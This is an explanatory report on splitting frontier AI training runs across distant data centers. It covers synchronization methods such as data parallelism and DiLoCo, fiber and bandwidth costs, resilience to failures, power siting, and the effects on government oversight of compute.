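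Nobody knows how many real sites fall into that first group. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that large cloud companies keep land in several places and often drop a site quietly, sometimes withdrawing before a vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a refusal. The country loses little if the company builds the same capacity in another county, but it loses more if the company builds a smaller campus or starts a year later, and no count of delays includes that loss.

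The designs of the surviving projects suggest that developers were trying to avoid grid delays. At least three of the seven Stargate sites, including Abilene, use on-site gas, which Epoch AI attributes to long queues for the grid and expects to raise costs. Abilene counts as a success in every list because it opened quickly, but its developer had to build a gas plant to do so.

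## How one training run can be split across distant sites

Developers could avoid some grid delays by splitting one training run across several smaller campuses. Engineers know how to do this, but it requires fiber between the campuses, slows training somewhat and, with certain methods, may produce a worse model.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways to split a training run across sites. In multi-site training, one company usually controls all the data centers and links them with dedicated fiber. In decentralized training over the internet, many owners share their machines over ordinary connections. Frontier developers can afford the fiber, so multi-site training matters more for the largest runs.

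### Why training stayed on one campus

Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). For each parameter, they compute a gradient, which measures how changing that parameter would affect the model's errors. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

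No single chip can hold a frontier model, so thousands of chips share the work and exchange results during every step, as Douillard, Donchev and colleagues explain in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). The amount the chips exchange depends on how engineers divide the work, and large runs combine several methods of dividing it.

| Method | What engineers divide | What the chips exchange | How often |
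|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The multiplications inside each layer of the model | Partial results | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs as input | Whenever part of a batch moves to the next group |
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients | Once per step |

Tensor parallelism depends most on short distances. Suppose a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange results four times per layer, or 400 times in each step. Each exchange has to finish before the next calculation can start. Between sites 1,000 km apart, a signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, so the exchanges would add at least two seconds to every step, however much fiber the developer laid. Inside a data center, a signal can arrive in around a microsecond.

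Pipeline parallelism needs fewer exchanges, but each group of layers still depends on a steady supply of results from the group before it. In *PowerScale*, Mehboob and Zink (2026) consider it inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance links. However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes small runs that used it over the internet. It also gets easier as models grow, because doubling the width of each layer roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the data passed between groups.

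A developer whose campuses are far apart would normally keep tensor and pipeline parallelism inside each campus and split only the batch between campuses. The campuses then have to communicate just once per training step.

### One step with data parallelism

Suppose the three campuses from the first section (0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 GW) train one model on batches of 190 million tokens. Each campus starts with an identical copy of the model.

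1. The campuses take 80, 60 and 50 million tokens, in proportion to their computing power.
2. Each campus computes the average gradient over its own tokens. For one particular parameter, the three results might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. The campuses combine these into a weighted average: (80 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.1) ÷ 190 = 0.205.
4. Each campus uses 0.205 to update its own copy, so the copies stay identical.

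Apart from small rounding differences, the result is the same as if one campus had processed the whole batch. Plain data parallelism across sites therefore slows training but doesn't make the model worse.

The third step is synchronization. Engineers call it an all-reduce because it adds up numbers from many machines and gives all of them the total. The simplest way would be to send all gradients to one central campus, but with 23 campuses the center would have to receive 22 full sets of gradients and send out 22 sets of results.

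Connecting the campuses in a ring avoids this. With three campuses, each splits its gradients into three parts. Campus 1 sends its first part to campus 2, which adds its own first part and sends the sum to campus 3. Campus 3 adds its own and then has the total for that part. Meanwhile, the other two parts travel around the ring from different starting points, so each campus ends up with the total for one part. The campuses then pass these totals around the ring until each campus has all three.

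If the data travels both ways around the ring at once, each link carries slightly less than one full set of gradients in each direction, however many campuses join. A developer can therefore add sites without increasing the capacity of every link.

### The timing formula

The time for one synchronization has two parts:

*synchronization time = distance ÷ signal speed + bits sent ÷ bandwidth*

Signals in fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or two thirds of the speed of light. The distance in the formula is the whole path the data travels, which for the ring is about its full length. A developer can reduce the second part of the formula by adding fiber, but can reduce the first part only by choosing sites that are closer together.

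Bandwidth is the main problem with training over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculated that it would take about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis applies the formula to a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber ring would connect the sites. One of the plants, in Maryland, produces only 2% of the electricity it could make in a year.

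Epoch AI uses these plants to show that a company could probably find enough power nearby, though it doubts that these particular plants would be ready to provide so much capacity. The grid would still need the plants at peak demand, so each site would have to be a flexible load, able to cut its power use at those times.

Epoch AI considered a run that would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days, and wanted synchronization to add no more than 5% to the training time.

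| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | about 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for synchronization | 5% of about 5 seconds | 250 ms |
| Delay from distance | 4,800 km ÷ 200,000 km per second | 24 ms |
| Data to send | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Sending time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | about 190 ms |
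| Total per synchronization | 24 ms + 190 ms | about 220 ms |

A 220 ms delay per update adds up to about four and a half days over 1.8 million updates. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the chips stop computing while the data travels. The chips compute the gradients for the last layers first, so a site can start sending those while it is still computing the rest.

A link of 6 petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Such a link is still feasible on land because one cable can hold many fibers. A pair of fibers carries 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second with standard equipment, so each link needs about 120 pairs. The computers could also handle the traffic, since the racks at the smallest site have external connections for about 44 petabits per second in total, several times what its two links need.

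Epoch AI put the cost of the network at about $410 million:

- Digging the route and laying the fiber would cost about $290 million, nearly all of it for the digging.
- Network switches at the 23 sites would cost about $120 million.

Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. The network would add less than 1% to the $90 billion construction cost.

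The estimate may be too low, because it has no separate line for the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. At a guessed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion and bring the network to a little over 2% of the construction cost. That would hardly change the decision for a company spending $240 billion.

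The type of model makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI assumed a mixture-of-experts model that uses 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for each token. The time per batch depends on the 4 trillion, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would take about as long to train and need only an eighteenth of the traffic. Frontier developers tend to prefer mixture-of-experts models, so the higher traffic is the right assumption for planning.

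### How large a batch can be

Most of the design depends on the batch of 1.1 billion tokens. A larger batch takes longer to process, so the sites synchronize less often and have more time for each exchange. But developers can't increase the batch size indefinitely, because a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, and beyond a certain size the extra accuracy helps very little.

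Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this with a formula for the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality:

*tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)*

A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens, while a run with a batch one tenth as large needs only 10% more than the minimum. Above the critical size, larger batches use much more computation and save little time.

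Epoch AI's run uses the critical batch size, so at least half of its computation speeds up training without improving the model. Epoch's 5% limit doesn't include this loss. A run on one campus would probably have much the same problem, because the loss comes mostly from using so many chips at once. Even a batch of 1.1 billion tokens gives each of the cluster's 3.7 million GPUs only about 300 tokens per step, and it would be hard to keep them busy with fewer.

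The 1.1 billion figure is a long extrapolation. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Their largest models had 3.3 billion parameters, and none of their runs used more than 0.55 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's run uses more than 3,600 times as many tokens.

Other research supports the general rule, but not at that scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the critical batch size depends mostly on the number of tokens and very little on the size of the model. But *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size rose quickly early in training and then leveled off. If it also levels off in much longer runs, 1.1 billion tokens is too high.

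The formula shows how much this would matter for the 10 GW run.

| Batch size | Time per batch | Time allowed at 5% | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 seconds | 240 ms | About 5.3 petabits per second, and Epoch AI chose 6 |
| 550 million tokens | 2.4 seconds | 120 ms | About 12 petabits per second |
| 110 million tokens | 0.48 seconds | 24 ms | No bandwidth is enough, because the distance alone takes 24 ms |

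The developer could afford to halve the batch by putting more fiber in the same trench. A batch of 110 million tokens would break the 5% limit. At 63 million tokens, the most DeepSeek v3 used per batch, the delay from distance alone would add about 9% to the training time if the chips sat idle while they waited.

A 9% delay would hardly stop a developer that couldn't find 10 GW in one place. It could also choose sites closer together. A 1,000 km ring would have a latency of only 5 ms.

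### Synchronizing less often

Another way to reduce the traffic is to let the sites train on their own for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method for this, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round works as follows:

1. All sites start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for, say, 100 steps without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and the copies gradually drift apart.
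3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting copy. All sites begin the next round from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and, after 100 steps, two sites have moved it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds had also lowered the parameter, the new value might be 0.89. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that using momentum gave better models than plain averaging.

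Each exchange still moves as much data as an ordinary synchronization, as *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out, but the sites need far fewer exchanges. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, 100 steps take 480 seconds. Sending 1.15 petabits in 5% of that time, or 24 seconds, requires 48 terabits per second, less than 1% of the original 6 petabits per second.

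A single pair of fibers could carry that, as could a quarter of the transatlantic MAREA cable. A developer could perhaps lease existing fiber instead of digging a new route, or link campuses on both sides of the Atlantic. A developer that still had to dig would save less than half of the $410 million, because the trench costs the same for one pair as for 120.

Training copies of a model separately is not equivalent to training them together, so the value of splitting a run depends on whether the resulting model is still as good. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that waiting 500 steps between exchanges did little harm to small models, but the number of sites also affects quality. Epoch AI concluded from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one copy to eight was like dividing the training computation by 1.5.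 On the same trend, 23 sites would lose the equivalent of about 45% of their computation.

If that were true of the 10 GW run, a developer that could lay its own fiber would save a few hundred million dollars on the network by using DiLoCo, but waste almost half of a $240 billion cluster. However, the trend comes from much smaller models, and newer versions of DiLoCo with eight copies have roughly matched ordinary training. I still expect a rich developer to synchronize at every step if it can get the fiber, because that avoids the risk of losing quality.

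### Sending the model in pieces

Ordinary DiLoCo leaves the fiber unused for 100 steps, then needs its full capacity at once while the chips sit idle. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 version, makes three changes.

One method divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them across sites at different times. With two fragments and a round of 100 steps, the sites might exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains separately at each site for 100 steps between exchanges, but the largest single transfer is half as big as it would be if the whole model were synchronized at once.

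The sites also keep training while a fragment travels. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each site merges it with its own copy, which has changed in the meantime. Before sending the outer gradients, the sites round each number in them to 4 bits.

If the 10 GW run used 100 equal fragments, the sites could send one fragment during each step and spread the traffic evenly over the 480 seconds.

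| Method | Data per full synchronization | Time available | Bandwidth per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.15 petabits | About 0.2 seconds | 6 petabits per second |
| Every 100 steps | 1.15 petabits | 24 seconds | 48 terabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, in fragments, while training continues | 1.15 petabits | 480 seconds | 2.4 terabits per second |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 0.29 petabits | 480 seconds | 0.6 terabits per second |

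The setup in the last row needs one ten-thousandth as much bandwidth as the one in the first. Nobody has trained a model close to this size with these methods, so the table's figures are calculations that assume the methods still work at this scale.

The changes also depend on one another, so a method that works in one combination may not work in another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model while the exchanges were under way, but without dividing the model into fragments. The training diverged, meaning the model's errors grew out of control.

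DiLoCo needs extra memory because each site has to keep the starting copy of the model and the outer optimizer's records. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues put the increase at 66% if all of this data stays on the AI chips. If sites synchronize the model one fragment at a time, most of the data can stay in the servers' ordinary memory until the chips need it, which cuts the increase on the chips to about 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

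### When a site fails or slows

With ordinary data parallelism, one slow site delays all the others. If one of the 23 sites ran at half speed and kept its usual share of the batch, every step would take 9.6 seconds instead of 4.8. Mehboob and Zink note that GPUs still draw roughly 25–35% of their peak power while they wait.

Engineers can fix a predictable slowdown by changing each site's share of the work. The smallest site has about 3% of the total capacity, so if it shut down for a few hours to help the grid, the others could take over its work and each step would take about 3% longer. Sudden failures are harder to handle, because the whole run may have to stop while the software removes the failed machines and reorganizes the rest.

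Such failures would be frequent at this scale. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 3.7 million would have a failure every eight or nine seconds, or about one every two steps. Once a year is a pessimistic assumption, but even a tenth of that rate would mean a failure every minute and a half.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips train without waiting for each other. Each group, called a learner, has its own copy of the model, and in a multi-site run each site could be one learner. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, collects model fragments from the learners, combines them and sends back the results while the learners keep training.

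The syncer needs fragments from only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the team's experiments. It then waits a little longer for the others, but only as long as this causes no delay. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If two learners use batches of the same size but one runs at half the speed of the other, the slower one gets half the weight.

A problem at one site then has much smaller effects on the rest:

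- **Slow site.** It contributes less to each update, and the others continue at full speed.
- **Failed site.** The syncer gives it a weight of zero until it returns.
- **Short interruption.** The site continues from its old copy and catches up as new fragments arrive.
- **Long interruption.** The site copies the model and the optimizer's records from a healthy site. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards.

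The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. Run as one synchronized group, the cluster did useful work 58% of the time, even though the software could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Split into eight learners, it did so 88% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the team found that a cluster split into N learners does useful work about as often as a single group with 1/N as many chips. By this rule, 23 learners sharing 3.7 million chips would match a single group of about 160,000 and do useful work nearly 88% of the time.

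A developer might use DiLoCo even where fiber is cheap, or on a single campus, and accept a slightly worse result from each hour of computation if the cluster did useful work for many more hours.

The method has some practical drawbacks. The long recovery moves data about three times the size of the model. If the 10 GW run did this within one round of 100 steps, it would need roughly 7 terabits per second on top of its usual 2.4, so a developer that bought only the minimum bandwidth would have trouble bringing sites back. Two runs with the same data can also turn out differently, because the result depends on which learners reported in time. The software records these events so that engineers looking for a fault can repeat a run exactly.

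### Why reinforcement learning is easier to split

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Most of the work is generating the attempts, and the machines that do this don't need to exchange gradients. Each site needs a recent copy of the model and sends back text. At 20 bits per token, a billion tokens of text come to 20 gigabits. One set of gradients in the 10 GW run is more than 50,000 times as large.

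The sites that generate attempts still have to receive new copies of the model, but the copies can arrive late. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts often come from a version that is two to five updates old. If an update took five minutes and the copies could be two updates behind, a site would have ten minutes to receive all 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that would require about 2 terabits per second. A site that failed would lose its unfinished attempts, but the other sites could continue.

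Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, used this method for a model called INTELLECT-2. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model. If a 10 GW run had the same ratio, and power use were proportional to computation, only 2 GW would have to be on one campus or on closely linked ones. The other 8 GW could be almost anywhere with power and a good network connection. The ratio comes from a small run that discarded many of its attempts, so it may differ for frontier runs.

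## What multi-site training has achieved and how far it eases siting

Companies have trained frontier models across several data centers, but they have published few details. The best measurements come from tests with fewer chips or smaller models than a frontier run uses.

| Run or network | Status | Model size | Distance | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B | Test | 340 billion parameters | About 1,000 km | Under 4% |
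| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Released model | Unknown | Nearby buildings | Unknown |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Released model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites | Working network | Unknown | About 1,100 km | Unknown |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | Test | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions | No comparison with one site |

### Training over dedicated fiber

In NVIDIA's 2025 test, engineers trained a model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then trained it again with the GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. NVIDIA reported that utilization fell from 51% to 49%. With that drop, a 100-day run would take about four days longer.

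Each site added up the gradients from its own GPUs before exchanging totals with the other, so much less data had to travel between the cities. The sites also sent gradients in pieces while the GPUs were still computing. The method is ordinary data parallelism, so splitting the run shouldn't have made the model worse. NVIDIA doesn't give the model's final error, the length of the run or the capacity of the link.

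A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as 1,000 km of fiber should need, probably because the cable followed an indirect route. If Epoch AI's 10 GW ring had the same problem, the delay from distance would double to about 48 ms, and each synchronization would take about 240 ms, still just within the 250 ms limit.

NVIDIA's test covered a realistic distance for a frontier run, but at a much smaller scale. If the GPUs were H100s, they needed only about 4 megawatts. A gigawatt run has far more chips that can delay a synchronization, so it might lose more than 4%.

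According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split its Gemini 2.5 training run across several nearby buildings. Mehboob and Zink write that Google trains its largest models across multiple campuses and metropolitan areas. The distance between sites matters for power because nearby buildings may share the same congested part of the grid. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model across several data centers. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.5 show that multi-site training was good enough for frontier products by 2025, but they don't show how far apart the sites can be.

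Microsoft has gone furthest in building a network for multi-site training. It has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

The company counts over 120,000 miles of fiber in the network. Fiber miles are usually counted separately for each strand, so a single 700-mile cable with about 170 strands would account for the whole figure. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says some of the fiber is older cable the company already owned. Reusing cable saves a developer from digging a new route and getting permits for it.

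It is less clear whether Microsoft has trained one model across both sites. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, as saying "it's not just a single site training an AI model". But Converge Digest describes a network that can move pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation between sites. The Wisconsin site could train a model while the Atlanta site generated data for it, which would need much less bandwidth than one synchronized run across both.

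Mehboob and Zink think Microsoft divides the model itself between the sites. A signal takes at least 5.6 ms to travel 700 miles, a delay that pipeline parallelism might tolerate but that is far too long for tensor parallelism. Microsoft finished the Wisconsin data center in June, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), so it now has the buildings to try a much larger run than NVIDIA's.

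Very large single clusters are still important. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a network that spreads traffic over many paths and steers around broken links, so one cluster can hold well over 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI and Microsoft have used the network to train their latest frontier models.

Smaller companies can now buy a multi-site cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber joins two data centers 83 km apart with 12 strands of leased fiber. WEKA, which supplies the product's storage and so has an interest in its sales, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). If all of that capacity is available in each direction, the sites could exchange 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model in about 0.12 seconds.

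### Results with less communication

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo provides the best evidence on training with infrequent synchronization. Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with eight groups of chips working separately. It then repeated both runs while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
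|---|---|---|
| Text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Image score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Text score, frequent failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Image score, frequent failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Bandwidth for eight sites, simulated | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second |

The bandwidth figures come from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) and imply a reduction of about 236-fold. The differences in scores are small enough to be noise, since the image score from ordinary training varied by almost a point between runs. The paper also reports similar scores for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

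These are benchmark scores, not the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. A small rise in loss might not show up in benchmarks but could still mean a frontier developer was wasting computation. The team found that its models also did well after fine-tuning, whereas an earlier study by Acker and colleagues found that another version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending the model's gradients once, at 16 bits each, would take roughly 40 to 100 seconds over these links, so conventional synchronization would leave the chips idle most of the time. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. That speedup applies to these slow links and not to a comparison with training on one campus,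 where the links are much better.

Two smaller experiments show how the method could help with power and chip shortages. In the first, Google simulated extra chips available for part of each day, as they might be when a local grid has spare power. Increasing from four groups of chips to 16 during those periods cut training time for a 2-billion-parameter model by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training.

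In the second, the team mixed two generations of chips, and the slowest group ran 18% slower than the fastest. When the software waited briefly for slower groups, the model was about as good as one trained with full synchronization. Without that wait, the average image score fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

The 5-billion-parameter run was still far smaller than frontier training runs. It took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much. In July, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the method as research.

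Results over slower connections are worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model over links of 100 to 200 megabits per second. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. It was 18.7 when eight copies of the model synchronized every 100 steps, but the chips were busy only 36% of the time on the slower links. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps kept them busy 85% of the time but gave a much worse perplexity of 28.2. With 16 copies, perplexity at 100 steps rose to 20.0.

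A frontier developer can avoid most of that tradeoff because a single pair of fibers carries at least 250,000 times as much data as those links. The effect of adding copies is more worrying because it could remain even with plenty of bandwidth. Google's results with eight groups are encouraging, but a developer would need to test more groups and much larger models before training across 23 sites.

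Mehboob and Zink's system, PowerScale, is designed to reduce the energy that split training wastes. It groups nearby sites into clusters. Sites within a cluster wait for one another, but each cluster sends its results to a global center whenever it is ready. In an emulation of 100 sites training a small image model, a basic method in which every site reported to the center in every round used 3.9 times as much energy as PowerScale, and the best earlier method used 2.4 times as much. With a small text model, the ratios were only 1.65 and 1.15.

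Both of PowerScale's comparisons are with other ways of splitting a run. Nearly all the savings came from less communication and waiting, while the energy used for computation hardly changed. Training on one campus would avoid most of the long-distance overhead, so PowerScale gives no reason to expect splitting a run to reduce its total energy use. PowerScale also assumed updates of 1.5 gigabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of what the sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would exchange.

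### How far internet training lags behind

Training over ordinary internet connections has produced useful models, but with about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 160 at most | 94.5% |
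| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 | 82% |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Unknown | Unknown | 5 × 10²⁶ | Unknown | Unknown |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the machines of volunteers who could join or leave at any time. The machines computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on some other tests, and the two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much splitting training across sites hurts performance. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

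Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developer stopped training after about two days, when it had used roughly 1/700 as much computation. It is mainly interesting because its layers were divided among single GPUs in five US data centers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one data center. That speed is impressive over the internet, but it would be a heavy loss for a company that can afford fiber.

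In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends lasted, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. For developers struggling to find gigawatt sites, multi-site training over their own fiber is a much better option.

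### Finding power in smaller pieces

Splitting training across sites makes it easier to find power. A developer that needs 4 GW could look for ten sites of 400 MW instead of one that can supply it all. It could use spare capacity near existing power plants and add another site later if it needed more power. This matters especially in the United States, where no transmission corridor has as much capacity as the largest lines in China, India and Europe, some of which carry more than 10 GW.

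Utilities may also prefer smaller customers. If a developer went bankrupt, a utility could find another buyer for 300 MW much more easily than for 5 GW, and it would have spent less on new lines. A sudden change in demand at a smaller site would also disturb the grid less.

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI gave another reason to prefer smaller sites, though it has since weakened. Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, partly because that much generation needs a large gas pipeline. The power company at OpenAI's Shackelford site now has a permit for about 2.6 GW of gas engines, so some developers can plan for more than a gigawatt on site. Others might still prefer smaller sites because pipelines can be delayed, as the one in New Mexico was.

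But splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the total demand for power. In NVIDIA's test, the split run needed about 4% more GPU time for the same work. If a developer used DiLoCo and had to make up for lost quality with extra computation, splitting would use even more energy. Splitting also doesn't supply more chips, and the fiber network adds a percent or two to the cost of construction.

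### More permits and more failures

Each new site needs its own permits. If a developer has a 59% chance of getting every permission at one site, as in the earlier example, it would have to apply at about 39 sites to get 23 approved. Local opposition can stop smaller sites too, since the projects that developers canceled after opposition in 2025 averaged only about 190 MW.

Refusals do less damage, however, when capacity is spread across many sites. If a county blocks one of 23 equal sites, the project loses about 4% of its capacity, whereas a refusal for a single campus stops the whole project. Spreading the sites gives less protection if a whole state stops approvals, unless enough of them are outside that state.

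The fiber route also needs permits, which Epoch AI expects to be complex for a network across several states, even though the fiber itself is cheap. Leasing existing cable would avoid much of the permitting, and low-communication training makes leasing more practical because it needs fewer fibers.

Long-distance links can also break, but most failures in a large run come from the chips. *Agora* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, far less often than the one per year in Google's simulation.

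At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 chips did in the simulation. Google's figures then imply that ordinary training would do useful work about 85% of the time and Decoupled DiLoCo about 97%. That advantage of about 12 percentage points is still worth having, but it is less than half the 30 points Google reported.

A single campus is also a safer investment if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but a new method might need constant communication among all the chips. A company that had spent $240 billion on scattered sites could have trouble using it. The growth of reinforcement learning, which is easier to split across sites, makes this less of a concern for now.

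### What companies are building

Epoch AI expected developers to prefer large campuses and to split training runs only when they had to. The subtitle of its report predicts that they will build multi-gigawatt data centers first, but the text describes single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites of up to a few gigawatts each for runs above 10 GW. It is therefore unclear whether runs between 1 and 10 GW, which should include most of the largest runs of the next few years, would be split.

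Developers are building bigger campuses and connecting them at the same time. Plans as of late 2026 support Epoch AI's view that companies prefer big campuses. Colossus 2 already has more than 1.2 GW of IT power, and OpenAI's sites in New Mexico and Shackelford County should each reach at least 2 GW. But Google and OpenAI were already splitting training runs across sites by 2025, when the largest site had only a few hundred megawatts, and Microsoft linked its Fairwater sites without waiting for a multi-gigawatt campus.

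A single campus could still be enough for the 1–2 GW runs that EPRI projects for 2028. The 4–16 GW runs it projects for 2030 would not fit at any of the seven planned Stargate sites, none of which is bigger than 2.2 GW. OpenAI's three Texas sites, in Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County, would together have 4.4 GW within a few hundred kilometers. If OpenAI linked them, it could reach the bottom of EPRI's 2030 range without a larger campus, though Texas's decisions would affect all three.

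In 2026 and 2027, while chips are scarce, splitting a training run across sites can make a company's largest run bigger but can't increase its total computing power. The company in the earlier example could use all 1.9 GW on its three campuses for one run, but only by moving or stopping its experiments and inference. If chips become plentiful in 2028 and 2029, splitting could also increase the total, because the company could install new chips at sites whose grid connections are too small for a frontier campus.

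## What split training runs mean for government oversight

If OpenAI linked its three Texas campuses for one training run, officials would see three separate projects, each with its own permits and power supply. They couldn't tell from those permits that the campuses were sharing a run, or how large it was. Many proposals for overseeing AI depend on a government being able to find out who is training the largest models, which big sites have made fairly easy until now.

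### Why large sites are useful to regulators

A gigawatt campus needs zoning approval, an air permit and usually a contract with a utility. Its owner therefore has to tell several public bodies who it is and how much power it expects to draw, long before any training starts. Kryś and colleagues list four features that make a single huge cluster convenient to oversee: it is detectable, quantifiable, excludable (someone can be refused access to the chips) and concentrated (few companies own such clusters).

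The size of a site also gives officials a rough idea of what it could train. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking their computing power and energy. Regulators can then use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, to guess how capable the next model will be. A 1 GW campus of Nvidia's GB200 racks can do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, so its power draw limits the size of a run, but only if the run uses no other campuses.

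Site records may also fail to identify the developer, because the developer often doesn't own the site. For example, Anthropic will use data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack rents from someone else, so the permits for those buildings may not mention Anthropic.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule can apply to a site, a total amount of computation, a model or a company. A bill in the U.S. Congress of 2023–24 applied to sites, defining a "covered data center" as machines in one physical location with a combined capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. GB200 racks would need about 55 MW to reach that capacity.

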